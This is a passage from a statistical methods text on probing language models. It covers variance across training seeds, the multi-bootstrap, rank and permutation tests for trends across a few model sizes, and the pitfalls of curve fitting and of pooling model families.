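
### Adding the two variances

The formula for the average of several models in the previous section assumed that each model had its own fresh items. Researchers usually test every model on the same items. If those items happen to be hard, they lower every model's score, and averaging over more models doesn't remove the error. For R training runs and n shared items, the variance of the mean score is approximately

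σ_run²/R + σ_item²/n,

where σ_run and σ_item are, as before, the standard deviations between runs and between items. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, derive the same two-part sum for any score that is an average over items. Their proof also contains a third term, for items that are hard for some runs and easy for others, which shrinks in proportion to 1/(R·n).

Suppose that σ_run is 0.03 and that the item error, σ_item/√n, is 0.024, which is about right for a probe with 64 percent accuracy on 400 items. The variance for one run is then 0.03² + 0.024² = 0.00148, and the standard deviation is 0.038.

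| Training runs | Items | Standard error of the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.015 |

A paper that tests one model on 400 items would normally report a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.05, which includes only the item error. That margin is right for a claim about the model, but for a claim about the training recipe it should be about ±0.075, and testing more items cannot reduce it below ±0.059.

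The five-run figures are slightly pessimistic because they are based on the assumption that all the runs fail on the same items. If the runs' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error for five runs and 400 items would be 0.017 instead of 0.027.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Thousands of papers have studied BERT, and most used the single set of weights that Google released. In 2021 Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 more times, with almost the same settings but a different random seed each time. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 Google TPU chips.

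They then measured gender bias with a method much like probing. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its activations to decide which person a pronoun refers to. They tested it on Winogender, a set of sentences about people in 60 occupations. Their bias score is the correlation between the classifier's gender leaning for each occupation and the proportion of women in that occupation in US labour statistics.

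Accuracy hardly varied between the 25 models, at 62.6 percent with a spread of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have reported that BERT has almost no gender bias on this test, or that it has a great deal.

Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers on each model, so they could separate the effect of the training seed from that of the classifier seed. The models' average bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.11. If the training seed had made no difference, the standard deviation would have been only 0.05. The classifier seeds therefore account for at most about a fifth of the variance (0.0025 of 0.0121).

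They also trained 25 more classifiers on each of five models. The correlations for four of the models moved closer together, so part of the apparent difference between them had been classifier noise. The fifth model still differed, with a correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.37 for one of the others (p = 0.009).

The pretraining seed mattered more on unfamiliar data. In a separate experiment, Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test items, two fine-tuned models agreed 93.6 percent of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 90.1 percent if they came from different runs. On items designed to defeat a common shortcut, they agreed 88.3 and 81.9 percent of the time, respectively, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points between pretraining seeds. These were fine-tuned models rather than probes, but a probe whose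 scores are stable across seeds on familiar text may also be less stable on a new kind of text.

### The multi-bootstrap

An ordinary bootstrap redraws items and ignores the variation between runs. Sellam and colleagues introduced the multi-bootstrap, which redraws runs and items together. It starts from a table with one row for each item and one column for each training run:

1. Draw as many items as the study has, at random and with repeats allowed.
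2. Draw as many training runs as the study has, in the same way.
3. Score each drawn run on the drawn items, and average the scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps, for example 1,000 times.
5. Use the spread of these averages to calculate a confidence interval.

To compare two methods, the researcher calculates the difference between their results in each round. The p-value for an improvement is the share of rounds in which the difference has the wrong sign. If both methods start from the same pretrained models, each round uses the same runs for both. If the models are unrelated, as with two model sizes, each round draws runs separately for each size but uses the same items for both.

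Sellam and colleagues used the paired version to test a treatment for gender bias. They continued training each of the 25 models on text in which they had randomly swapped the gender of pronouns. The average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). The ranges before and after treatment overlapped, but the researchers could compare each treated model with the same model before treatment.

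Another 25 models were trained on the altered text from the beginning. Their average correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the models that saw this text only at the end. The p-value for this difference depends heavily on what the bootstrap resamples.

| Redrawn in each round | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who resampled only the runs would have reported a clear improvement. With 25 runs of each kind but only 60 occupations, this study was limited more by its number of items than by its number of runs. Most probing studies are limited more by their number of runs.

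The multi-bootstrap can't make up for having too few runs. If a study has one run per model size, every round draws that run, and the method becomes an ordinary bootstrap over items. With three runs, one round in nine uses the same run three times. The resampled averages also vary too little, so the part of the standard error that comes from the runs is only √(2/3), or 82 percent, of what the usual formula gives. The proof that the method works applies in the limit as the numbers of runs and items both become large.

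### Ten runs at each of five sizes

*PolyPythias* adds nine new training runs for each of five small Pythia models (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). With the originals, there are ten runs per size, so researchers can check whether a probing trend holds when the models are retrained.

The researchers trained probes for seven properties of text, including parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, named entities and sentiment. Each probe learned a weighted average of all the model's layers, so they didn't have to pick a best layer. They scored the probes with macro-F1, a measure of classification quality that gives every class equal weight. They also measured how compactly a probe could encode the labels, relative to a probe on the same model before training.

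Probe scores rose with model size for both grammar and meaning, and the researchers report that this pattern held across seeds. At every size, the scores began to rise around step 1,000 of 143,000 and came close to their final values by step 10,000, though some later fell in the smallest models. On the compactness measure, models above 100 million parameters did better by 5 to 10 percentage points for named entities and sentiment, but the sizes ended up about equal for grammatical tasks.

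*PolyPythias* also reports correlations of 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for compactness and 0.94 for how fast the probe's directions change during training. These correlations compare the learning curves of different model sizes, and the researchers average over seeds afterwards. They show that small and large models learn on a similar timetable. A correlation ignores differences in level, so two sizes could have a correlation of 1 even if one always scored 0.3 higher. The evidence for agreement between seeds is the narrow spread of the curves within each size.

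Training runs with similar scores can still give different answers to the same questions. The researchers compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, κ between two runs of the same model size was about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, this means the two runs agree about 62 percent of the time.

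In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, training loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. The researchers defined an outlier as a run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size on at least one of four tasks, and these were the only two among all 50 runs. One was much worse than the other. A regression reproduces the ten runs' average accuracies almost exactly. On its standardised scale, the worse run has a value of −2.80 and the other −0.57, while the remaining eight lie between 0.29 and 0.49. The milder failure looks mild partly because the severe one inflates the standard deviation.

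Two unstable runs out of ten give a poor estimate of how often such failures happen, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 56 percent. The other four sizes had no unstable runs in ten, but the true rate for each could still be as high as 31 percent. The data also do not establish that instability grows with model size. If two failures fell at random among the 50 runs, both would occur at the same size 18 percent of the time.

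Other evidence suggests that the largest models were less regular. The researchers used weight statistics to assign every checkpoint to one of five phases of training. At 160 million parameters, all the runs left the first phase at around step 2,000. At 410 million, even without the two outliers, the runs left it at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps.

The average probing trend was stable, so a rise measured on several runs per size would probably reappear in a new set of runs, at least for these properties and sizes. But a researcher who used only one 410-million-parameter model might have picked a failed run and seen scores fall at the largest size. Three runs chosen at random from the ten would include neither failed run 47 percent of the time, so a few repeats can easily make training look more reliable than it is.

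### How many runs are enough

A 95 percent confidence interval for the mean of a few runs is wide because the spread has to be estimated from the same few runs. If s is the standard deviation of the R runs' scores, the half-width is t·s/√R, where t comes from Student's t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. We can also use these scores to compute an interval for the true standard deviation, σ_run. Both intervals assume that scores are roughly normal.

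| Runs | Half-width for the mean | 95% interval for σ_run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 s | 0.5 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | 1.2 s | 0.6 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | 0.7 s | 0.7 s to 1.8 s |
| 25 | 0.4 s | 0.8 s to 1.4 s |

The three Greek runs had a mean of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is 73.8 ± 10.9 for the mean and 2.3 to 28 points for the standard deviation between runs (σ_run). Both intervals assume that runs vary normally, which is doubtful because two runs were nearly identical and one collapsed. Three runs were enough to show that the seed could matter more than the effects under study, but not how much it usually matters.

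Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculated how many runs they would have needed. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods at the 5 percent level with 90 percent power, each method needs about

2·((1.96 + 1.28)·σ_run/Δ)²

runs. With σ_run at 4.4 points, their largest effect of 6.3 points would require 11 runs per method, and an effect of 3.2 points would require 40. They couldn't afford either. For the probe in the earlier example, with σ_run at three points, establishing a three-point rise between two model sizes would take about 21 runs of each size. A six-point rise would take about six. The formula leaves out item error and is slightly optimistic when the number of runs is small.

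The number of training runs limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. With three runs at each of two model sizes, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three. Even if every large model beats every small one, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A researcher who predicted the direction in advance could use a one-sided test, which has a minimum of 1/20, or 0.05. With four runs per size, the two-sided minimum falls to 2/70, or about 0.029.

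### What repeats inside the network

Researchers studying individual components have found that some features of a network appear with every seed and others don't. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on a task that requires repeating a code word from earlier in the text. All six runs learned the task, but each relied on different attention heads, the components that move information between words. In one run, disabling four heads cut accuracy from about 96 to 20 percent, while disabling four randomly chosen heads in the same layer had no effect.

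*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studies a simpler kind of head, one that attends to the previous word, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in every size, and their development was nearly the same from seed to seed, with an average correlation of 0.99. The layer they formed in was less predictable. In the smallest model it was the third in some runs and the fourth in others, so outcomes across seeds can fall into two clusters.

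A probe reads all the activations in a layer, so its accuracy can depend on which layer computes the information, but not on which head within that layer does. A researcher who chooses a layer on one training run and then probes the same layer in other runs could mistake a move to another layer for a loss of information. It is safer to choose the layer separately for each run, on validation items.

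Trott also found that these heads appeared earlier, developed faster and attended more strongly to the previous word in larger models. This trend has more support than most size trends because it is based on several runs per size.

### Models that nobody can retrain

An obvious objection is that nobody will train a 70-billion-parameter model ten times to put an error bar on a probe.

Trott accepts this objection and adds that even the existing models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, because developers build them for particular research or commercial purposes. But he argues that checking a general claim is no less important for being difficult. Researchers who only want to describe one particular model don't need this check, but most interpretability researchers want to say something about language models in general. He suggests that they start with the easiest case, which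 is checking whether a finding holds across seeds of the same small model. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to hold across different models.

Small models trained with several seeds are publicly available. They include the 25 BERT models, *PolyPythias*, and ten runs of GPT-2 across two sizes. A larger experiment trained ten models with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture, but their checkpoints are not public.

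Repeat runs with different seeds tend to be missing at the model sizes where a trend is most in doubt. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, measured how well Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared distances between the models' activations with human judgements of how related the meanings are. The share of variance explained rose from 0.15 in the smallest model to 0.60 at 6.9 billion parameters, then fell to about 0.57 at 12 billion. For the smallest model, they repeated their analysis of how the ability develops using all the seeds, and found that different heads specialised in different runs. But the two largest sizes have only one run each, so we can't tell whether the drop at 12 billion would recur in other runs.

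Partial retraining takes less compute. A researcher can fine-tune a released model several times, or continue training from a late checkpoint with new data orders. The results reflect only the variation that arises after the runs separate, so they will usually underestimate the variation between full training runs. This was evident in the BERT models, where fine-tuned models agreed more often when they shared a pretraining run. A researcher can also train new models from the beginning and stop early, but early checkpoints may not reliably predict final accuracy. In *PolyPythias*, the unstable runs began to diverge well before their scores dropped, but predicting final accuracy reliably from the weights took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

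When no repeated runs exist, a researcher can still calculate how much variation between runs a result could withstand. Suppose a probe scores ten points higher on a large model than on a small one, with one run of each and independent item errors of 2.4 points. The 95 percent margin for the difference is

1.96·√(2·(σ_run² + 2.4²)),

which stays below ten points only if σ_run is less than 2.7. If small models with several seeds show a spread of one point for the same property, the difference is probably real, provided that the large models are about as stable. If they show a spread of three points, the margin is 10.6, and a second run of each model could plausibly reverse the result.

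## Testing for a trend across a few model sizes

Retraining a model shows how much its probe score varies, but it doesn't add model sizes. Many claims that a property becomes more decodable with scale depend on a single score from each of three to eight models. With so few scores, a researcher can find the probability that they would rise at every step by chance by counting the possible orderings.

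### Counting the possible orders

Suppose a researcher predicts that scores rise with model size, then probes three models from one family. Under the null hypothesis that size makes no difference, the three scores are exchangeable, so all 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders are equally likely. Only one of those orders rises throughout, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, even when the scores rise exactly as predicted.

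As with checkpoints, n sizes can be ordered in n! ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/n! for a predicted rise and 2/n! for a two-sided test. The last two columns show the p-values when one pair of neighbouring sizes is in the wrong order.

| Sizes | Orders | Perfect, one-sided | Perfect, two-sided | One swap, one-sided | One swap, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
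| 4 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.0083 | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0083 | 0.017 |

Swapping two adjacent model sizes in a perfect order raises the p-value as much as removing one size. For example, five sizes with one such swap give the same p-value as four sizes in perfect order.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández (2012), in *The Failure of the Law of Brevity in Two New World Primates*, derived the same limits when studying whether animals use shorter calls more often than longer ones. Earlier researchers had found no such pattern in golden-backed uakaris, a South American monkey, but their data included only seven types of call. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández argue that this is too few to count the species as an exception. They point out that more recordings would make the correlation more accurate but would not increase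 the number of call types the monkeys have. Similarly, more test items make each probe score more accurate, which helps reveal a real trend, but they can't lower the minimum p-value.

Separately trained models are closer to independent than checkpoints from one run. But exchangeability also requires the scores at every size to have the same distribution, including the same spread. Suppose five sizes have the same average score, but the largest model's score varies far more than the others. It will then be the highest about half the time instead of one time in five, and the chance that scores increase at every step up in size rises from 1/120 to about 1/48. Best-layer scores can also break exchangeability, because deeper models have more layers from which to pick the best score. The standard trend test assumes independent values from a single distribution, as Romano and Tirlea emphasize, so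 rejecting that assumption doesn't by itself establish a trend.

### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the model sizes. Suppose models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters have AUROCs of 0.61, 0.66, 0.65, 0.71 and 0.75. The scores rank 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 from the smallest model to the largest.

Spearman's coefficient uses d, the difference between a model's rank by size and its rank by score:

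ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

Two models are each one rank out of place, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Kendall's coefficient, τ, compares every pair of models. The larger model scores higher in nine of the ten pairs and lower in one, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. This is the Mann–Kendall statistic with model size in place of time. Both coefficients range from −1, when the score falls with every increase in size, to 1, when it rises with every increase.

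Only five of the 120 orders have a ρ of at least 0.9: the perfect rise and the four with one adjacent swap. The p-value is therefore 5/120, or 0.042, for a one-sided test of a predicted rise, and 0.083 for a two-sided test. Kendall's τ gives the same p-values here, but if the scores ranked 1, 2, 5, 4 and 3, the one-sided p-value would be 0.18 with Spearman's coefficient and 0.24 with Kendall's. A researcher should choose between them before seeing the scores.

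Much statistical software doesn't count the orders. It uses an approximation instead, converting ρ to

t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

and looking up the result in Student's t distribution. For the five models above, this gives a two-sided p-value of 0.037 instead of 0.083. For a perfect order, the formula divides by zero and the p-value comes out as zero, even with only three sizes. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, call the test in most software packages theoretically incorrect and warn that it performs poorly in small samples.

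The mistake is easy to make. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández also analysed a group of six marmoset calls, for which they report ρ = −0.886 and p = 0.019. That p-value matches the approximation, but 24 of the 720 possible orders give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.033.

### Twenty concepts on four sizes

A perfect rise over four sizes has a one-sided p-value of 0.042, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.05. But researchers often probe many concepts and highlight the ones that rise. If a researcher probes 20 unrelated concepts on four sizes and size affects none of them, the expected number of perfect rises is 20/24, or about 0.8, and the chance of at least one is 57 percent. If the researcher would also report perfect falls, the expected number of perfect orders doubles to 1.7.

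A Bonferroni correction for 20 concepts lowers the cut-off to 0.0025. A one-sided test then needs at least six model sizes, and a two-sided test needs at least seven.

The concepts' scores are usually related, because the researcher probes every concept on the same models. If the smallest model trained badly, many probes may score low on it, and the scores for many concepts will then seem to rise together. The expected number of perfect rises is still 0.8, but they tend to occur together. Finding five perfect rises among 20 concepts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each concept had its own set of models.

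The researcher can combine the concepts into one test by counting how many rise with model size, then shuffling the four sizes and counting again. Each shuffle is applied to every concept, just as the max-statistic test applies the same shuffle to every layer. Four sizes have only 24 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.042, no matter how many concepts the researcher probes.

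### Fitting a slope

In the invented ladder, the two-billion-parameter model beats the four-billion-parameter one by only 0.01. A rank test treats this reversal the same as one of 0.05. A slope takes the size of each difference into account. If x is the number of times the parameter count has doubled and y is the score, the least-squares slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)/Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. For the ladder, b is 0.033 per doubling.

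A researcher can use this slope in a permutation test. Only two of the 120 orders, the observed one and the perfect one, have a slope of at least 0.033. *Hypothesis testing at the extremes* (2014) shows that under permutation the slope is equivalent to the ordinary correlation coefficient, so the correlation would give the same p-value.

The more common method is to divide the slope by its estimated standard error and compare the result with Student's t distribution. These tests give quite different p-values for the same five scores.

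| Test | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all orders counted | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Slope, all orders counted | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Slope, t distribution | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The t-test can give a p-value below 2/120 because it assumes more than the permutation test does. It assumes that the true scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and that deviations from that line are independent, normally distributed and equally spread at every size. Five scores are too few to check these assumptions. The straight line also can't continue indefinitely, because an AUROC can't exceed 1.

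Even with these assumptions, the test has little power. Let σ be the standard deviation of a score around the line, including training variation and item error. For five equally spaced sizes, Σ(x − x̄)² = 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the slope's standard error is σ/√10. If the true rise per step equals σ, the slope is √10, or about 3.2, times its standard error. Fitting a line to five scores leaves three degrees of freedom, for which the two-sided critical value is also about 3.2. The table gives the same comparison for other numbers of sizes.

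| Sizes | True slope ÷ standard error | Two-sided critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

With five sizes, the t-test detects this trend 57 percent of the time. A two-sided rank test detects it only about 25 percent of the time, because it requires a perfect order and noise usually swaps at least one pair.

If σ is 0.038, as in the earlier example of one training run tested on 400 items, the trend in this example is sizeable, with the true score rising by 0.15 from the smallest model to the largest. For 80 percent power, the rise would have to be about 0.2. If every model answers the same test items, a somewhat smaller rise would give the same power, because shared item error has less effect on the slope.

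Uneven spacing between model sizes can also give one model too much influence over the fitted line. On a logarithmic scale, the 70-billion-parameter model in Marks and Tegmark's comparison is far from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter ones, so a line fitted to the three scores would pass almost exactly through the largest model's score. If that score changed by ten points, the line would move by about 9.5 points at that model size. The slope would mostly reflect the difference between the score from one training run and the average of the scores from two others.

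### Several curves through the same points

To predict the scores of larger models, researchers often fit a curve, usually a power law, in which the score is proportional to the model size N raised to a fixed exponent. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of papers on how performance changes with scale, found that most of them fit some kind of power law. The reasons for choosing a particular form included intuition, earlier results, existing code and the available data.

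Five noisy scores hardly constrain this choice. The table shows three curves fitted to the invented ladder, with N in billions of parameters. The last one levels off at 0.9.

| Curve | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion | 1,024 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.75 | Unknown |
| Line: 0.610 + 0.033·log₂N | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Power law: 0.612·N^0.070 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
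| Plateau: 0.900 − 0.298·N^−0.224 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The curves are within 0.01 of one another at all five measured sizes, which is less than the scatter of the scores around any of them. But at about a trillion parameters, one curve predicts a nearly perfect probe, while another predicts a probe that still ranks one pair in six incorrectly.

*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) found similar ambiguity in toy systems that discover mathematical rules. It compared four types of curve on 213 short growth records, each with at least eight time points. By a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters, a stretched exponential fitted best in 49 percent of the records, a straight line in 22 percent, a power law in 16 percent and a log-normal curve in 13 percent. When the records extended to at least 200 time points, a power law that levels off fitted best in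 all five cases. The short records could not determine the levelling-off parameter because growth had not yet slowed.

Even with the same formula, two fits to the same data can give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied curves that predict a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. In one set of artificial data, they found two power-law fits whose fitting errors were both within 1 percent of the best possible. They extended both fits to 300 times the largest amount of training compute in the data. There, the two estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

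They also examined four published datasets. Curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this variation arose because the standard method did not find the best fit, and its fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. The artificial example shows that better fitting would not remove all of the variation.

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a trend follows a power law or an exponential curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) measured how loss falls with the amount of training data, and the best power-law fits had mean squared errors 50 to 100 times lower than the best exponential fits. Finding a difference this large requires precise measurements over a wide range, which a few probe scores from single training runs don't provide.

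One way to check a trend is to fit the curve without the largest model and see whether it predicts that model's score. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends held-out sizes and repeated seeds for this purpose. It also shows that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further a forecast extends beyond the data. With five sizes, a held-out test is weak, because only four scores remain for the fit and many curves could predict the fifth. A failed prediction is still evidence that the curve shouldn't be extended.

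### Pooling model families

Researchers can get more models by combining families, but this can reverse a trend. Suppose an older family has models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, which score 0.66, 0.64 and 0.62. A newer family has models with 8, 16 and 32 billion parameters, which score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76. A line fitted to all six scores rises by 0.03 per doubling in size, although the score falls by 0.02 per doubling within each family. The pooled line rises because the newer family's models are larger and also score higher, perhaps because their training data is better.

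This is Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give a medical example in which a higher dose is associated with better recovery overall but worse recovery among men and women separately. They argue that the paradox is more common than researchers assume and that people are poor at noticing it. Plotting each family as a separate line makes the reversal easy to see.

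The permutation test should also keep the families apart. An unrestricted shuffle moves scores between families, so it treats any difference between families as if it were chance. If the newer family has larger models, that difference can look like a trend with size. Instead, the researcher can proceed as follows:

1. In each family, count the pairs in which the larger model scores higher and subtract the pairs in which it scores lower.
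2. Add the results for all families.
3. Shuffle the scores among the sizes of each family, never between families, and recalculate the total.
4. Repeat for every possible arrangement and calculate the one-sided p-value as usual.

*Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes this kind of restricted shuffle for brain-imaging data. The shuffle is valid if the observations within each group are exchangeable, even if the groups differ in size or in their distributions. The number of arrangements is the product n₁!·n₂!·…, where each n is the number of models in one family, so a family with only one model adds nothing to the test. Two families of three models have 6 × 6 = 36 arrangements, compared with 720 for an unrestricted shuffle of six models. Three families of three have 216, so a perfect rise in all three gives p = 1/216 ≈ 0.0046.

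A low p-value doesn't mean that the trend holds in every family. Suppose scores rise at every step over the five sizes of one family and fall over the two sizes of another. There are 10 rising pairs of sizes and 1 falling pair, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9. Of the 240 possible arrangements, 6 give a total at least that high, so p = 0.025. The low p-value comes entirely from the larger family. If each family counts once instead, scores would rise in all three of three families by chance one time in eight.

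### Choosing the horizontal axis

"Larger" usually refers to the number of parameters, but training compute or a benchmark score may be a better measure for a claim about capability. Within a family trained on the same amount of text, parameters and compute put the models in the same order, so rank tests give the same p-value for both. Across families, the orders can differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula that training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this formula, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes over four times as much compute as a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion.

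Researchers also count parameters in different ways, for example with or without the embeddings. Lourie and colleagues note that this was one reason two influential studies disagreed about how quickly models should grow relative to their training data. In their own experiments, six ways of counting gave similar results, while tuning mattered much more, especially in small models. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of the training settings they tried came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If small models are more often badly tuned, a rise in probe scores with size may partly reflect better training.

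A benchmark score measures capability more directly, but it is noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis usually makes a fitted slope too shallow. The benchmark and probe scores can also move together for reasons unrelated to size. If one training run goes badly, both may drop, which creates a rising trend even among models of the same size. Such a trend could support a claim about capability but not one about scale. Loss is another option within a family. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. Models from different families usually were not.

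Choosing the axis after seeing the scores increases the chance of a false positive. Suppose four models fall in a different order when ranked by parameters, by compute and by benchmark score. The probe scores can match at most one of these three orders, so if there is no real relationship, the probability that they rise at every step along one of the axes is 3/24, or 12.5 percent. A researcher who reports only that axis would give the p-value as 1/24, or 0.042.

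The simplest remedy is to name the axis in advance. A researcher who wants to try several axes can apply the max-statistic test to them instead of to layers. In this example, the test would correctly assign a p-value of 3/24 to a perfect rise.

Controlling for another variable, such as the amount of training text, is harder. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes the Freedman–Lane procedure, which first predicts the scores from that variable alone. It then shuffles the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and recalculates the trend. The test is only approximately valid, because the errors come from a fitted model and are not independent. The smallest simulated datasets in that paper had 12 observations, which is more than most model families can provide.

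### No significant trend and no trend

With three sizes, a two-sided rank test always gives a p-value of at least 0.33, so the result will be "no significant trend" whatever the scores are. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes mistaking a non-significant result for no effect as one of the most common misinterpretations in science.

An equivalence test can show that a slope is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher first chooses bounds, such as a change in AUROC of 0.01 in either direction per doubling of model size. Two one-sided tests then check whether the slope is below the upper bound and above the lower bound. If both are significant at 0.05, the researcher can conclude that any trend is negligible. This is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the slope lies within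 the bounds.

Suppose five models give a slope of 0.002 per doubling with a standard error of 0.006. The 90 percent interval is 0.002 ± 2.35 × 0.006, or from −0.012 to 0.016. The interval includes zero, so there is no significant trend, but it also extends beyond both equivalence bounds, so there is no evidence of equivalence either, and the study is inconclusive. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, also describes how a trend can be both significantly different from zero and small enough to be negligible, which can happen when measurements are very precise.

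Showing equivalence requires more precision than most small studies have. With five sizes and bounds of ±0.01, the scores' standard deviation around the line would have to be below about 0.013, even if the estimated slope were zero. With a standard deviation of 0.038, an estimated slope of zero would still be consistent with a rise of 0.11 from the smallest model to the largest.

Correlations are even less informative with so few models. Under Lakens's formula, a correlation of exactly zero across five models has a 90 percent interval from −0.82 to 0.82. The formula can't be used with three models because it divides by zero. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* warns that this kind of test doesn't keep to its stated error rate when samples and bounds are small. Campbell (2020), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes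 in linear regression*, recommends standardized measures especially when variables have arbitrary scales. For a probe, the change in AUROC per doubling already has a clear meaning, so bounds on the slope are easier to justify.

The bounds should reflect the smallest trend that would matter to the claim. A developer who wants to know whether larger models will recognise its safety tests might choose a rise in recognition that would change how it designs them. For a replication, another option, described by Lakens, is the smallest effect that the original study had at least a 33 percent chance of detecting. In his example, the original study found that people who saw organic food made harsher moral judgements. A replication with 184 people found a difference of 0.03 on a seven-point scale and could rule out differences larger than the bound of 0.384.

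Scores can differ between sizes even when the slope is exactly zero. For example, scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60 over five equally spaced sizes have a slope of zero.

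## Trends that change direction as models grow

A slope doesn't show where a trend changes direction. In Manek's study, the probe scores for Qwen 2.5 rise over three sizes and drop at the fourth. A drop like this could have any of four causes. The test items may happen to suit the smaller model. The larger model may come from an unlucky training run, like the two unstable runs in *PolyPythias*. The developer may have changed the training recipe between the two sizes. Or the trend may really reverse, so that larger models trained the same way carry less of the information.

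| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Item noise | The drop disappears when the researcher tests the same models on new items |
| Unlucky run | The drop persists on new items, but disappears in most new runs of the same recipe |
| Change of recipe | The drop persists in new runs, but disappears when both sizes have the same recipe |
| Real reversal | The drop persists in all these checks and recurs in other families |

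Testing new items takes little effort, but the second and third checks require retraining the models. A researcher who cannot retrain them can check whether scores for many unrelated properties also drop at the same size, as they may after an unlucky run or a change of recipe. The developer's documentation may show whether the recipe changed at that size.

A developer may change the recipe between sizes by using different data, or by training only the small models to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Distillation could raise the small models' scores and make the first size trained without it seem worse. The developer may also add layers for one increase in size and widen the layers for the next.

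Uneven tuning can hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues varied how many training settings they tried for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With four settings per size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss. With 64, the relation was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to measure it accurately.

### Hundreds of training runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how much a single run can mislead, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the answer backwards. The counting models trained on problems of length up to 30 and were tested at length 60, while the addition models trained on lengths up to 35 and were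 tested at 40. At each model size, the researchers trained 250 models for counting and 200 for addition, changing only the training seed.

At many model sizes, some runs solved most of the long problems, others solved almost none, and few fell in between.

Zhao and colleagues then plotted the curves a researcher would see with only one run per size, using the same seed number at every size. On the counting task, seed 205 gives a nearly straight rise, while seed 93 gives a sudden jump. They picked these two as the most extreme of the 250. The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws. A curve looks smooth when runs at neighbouring sizes come from the same cluster and abrupt when they come from different ones.

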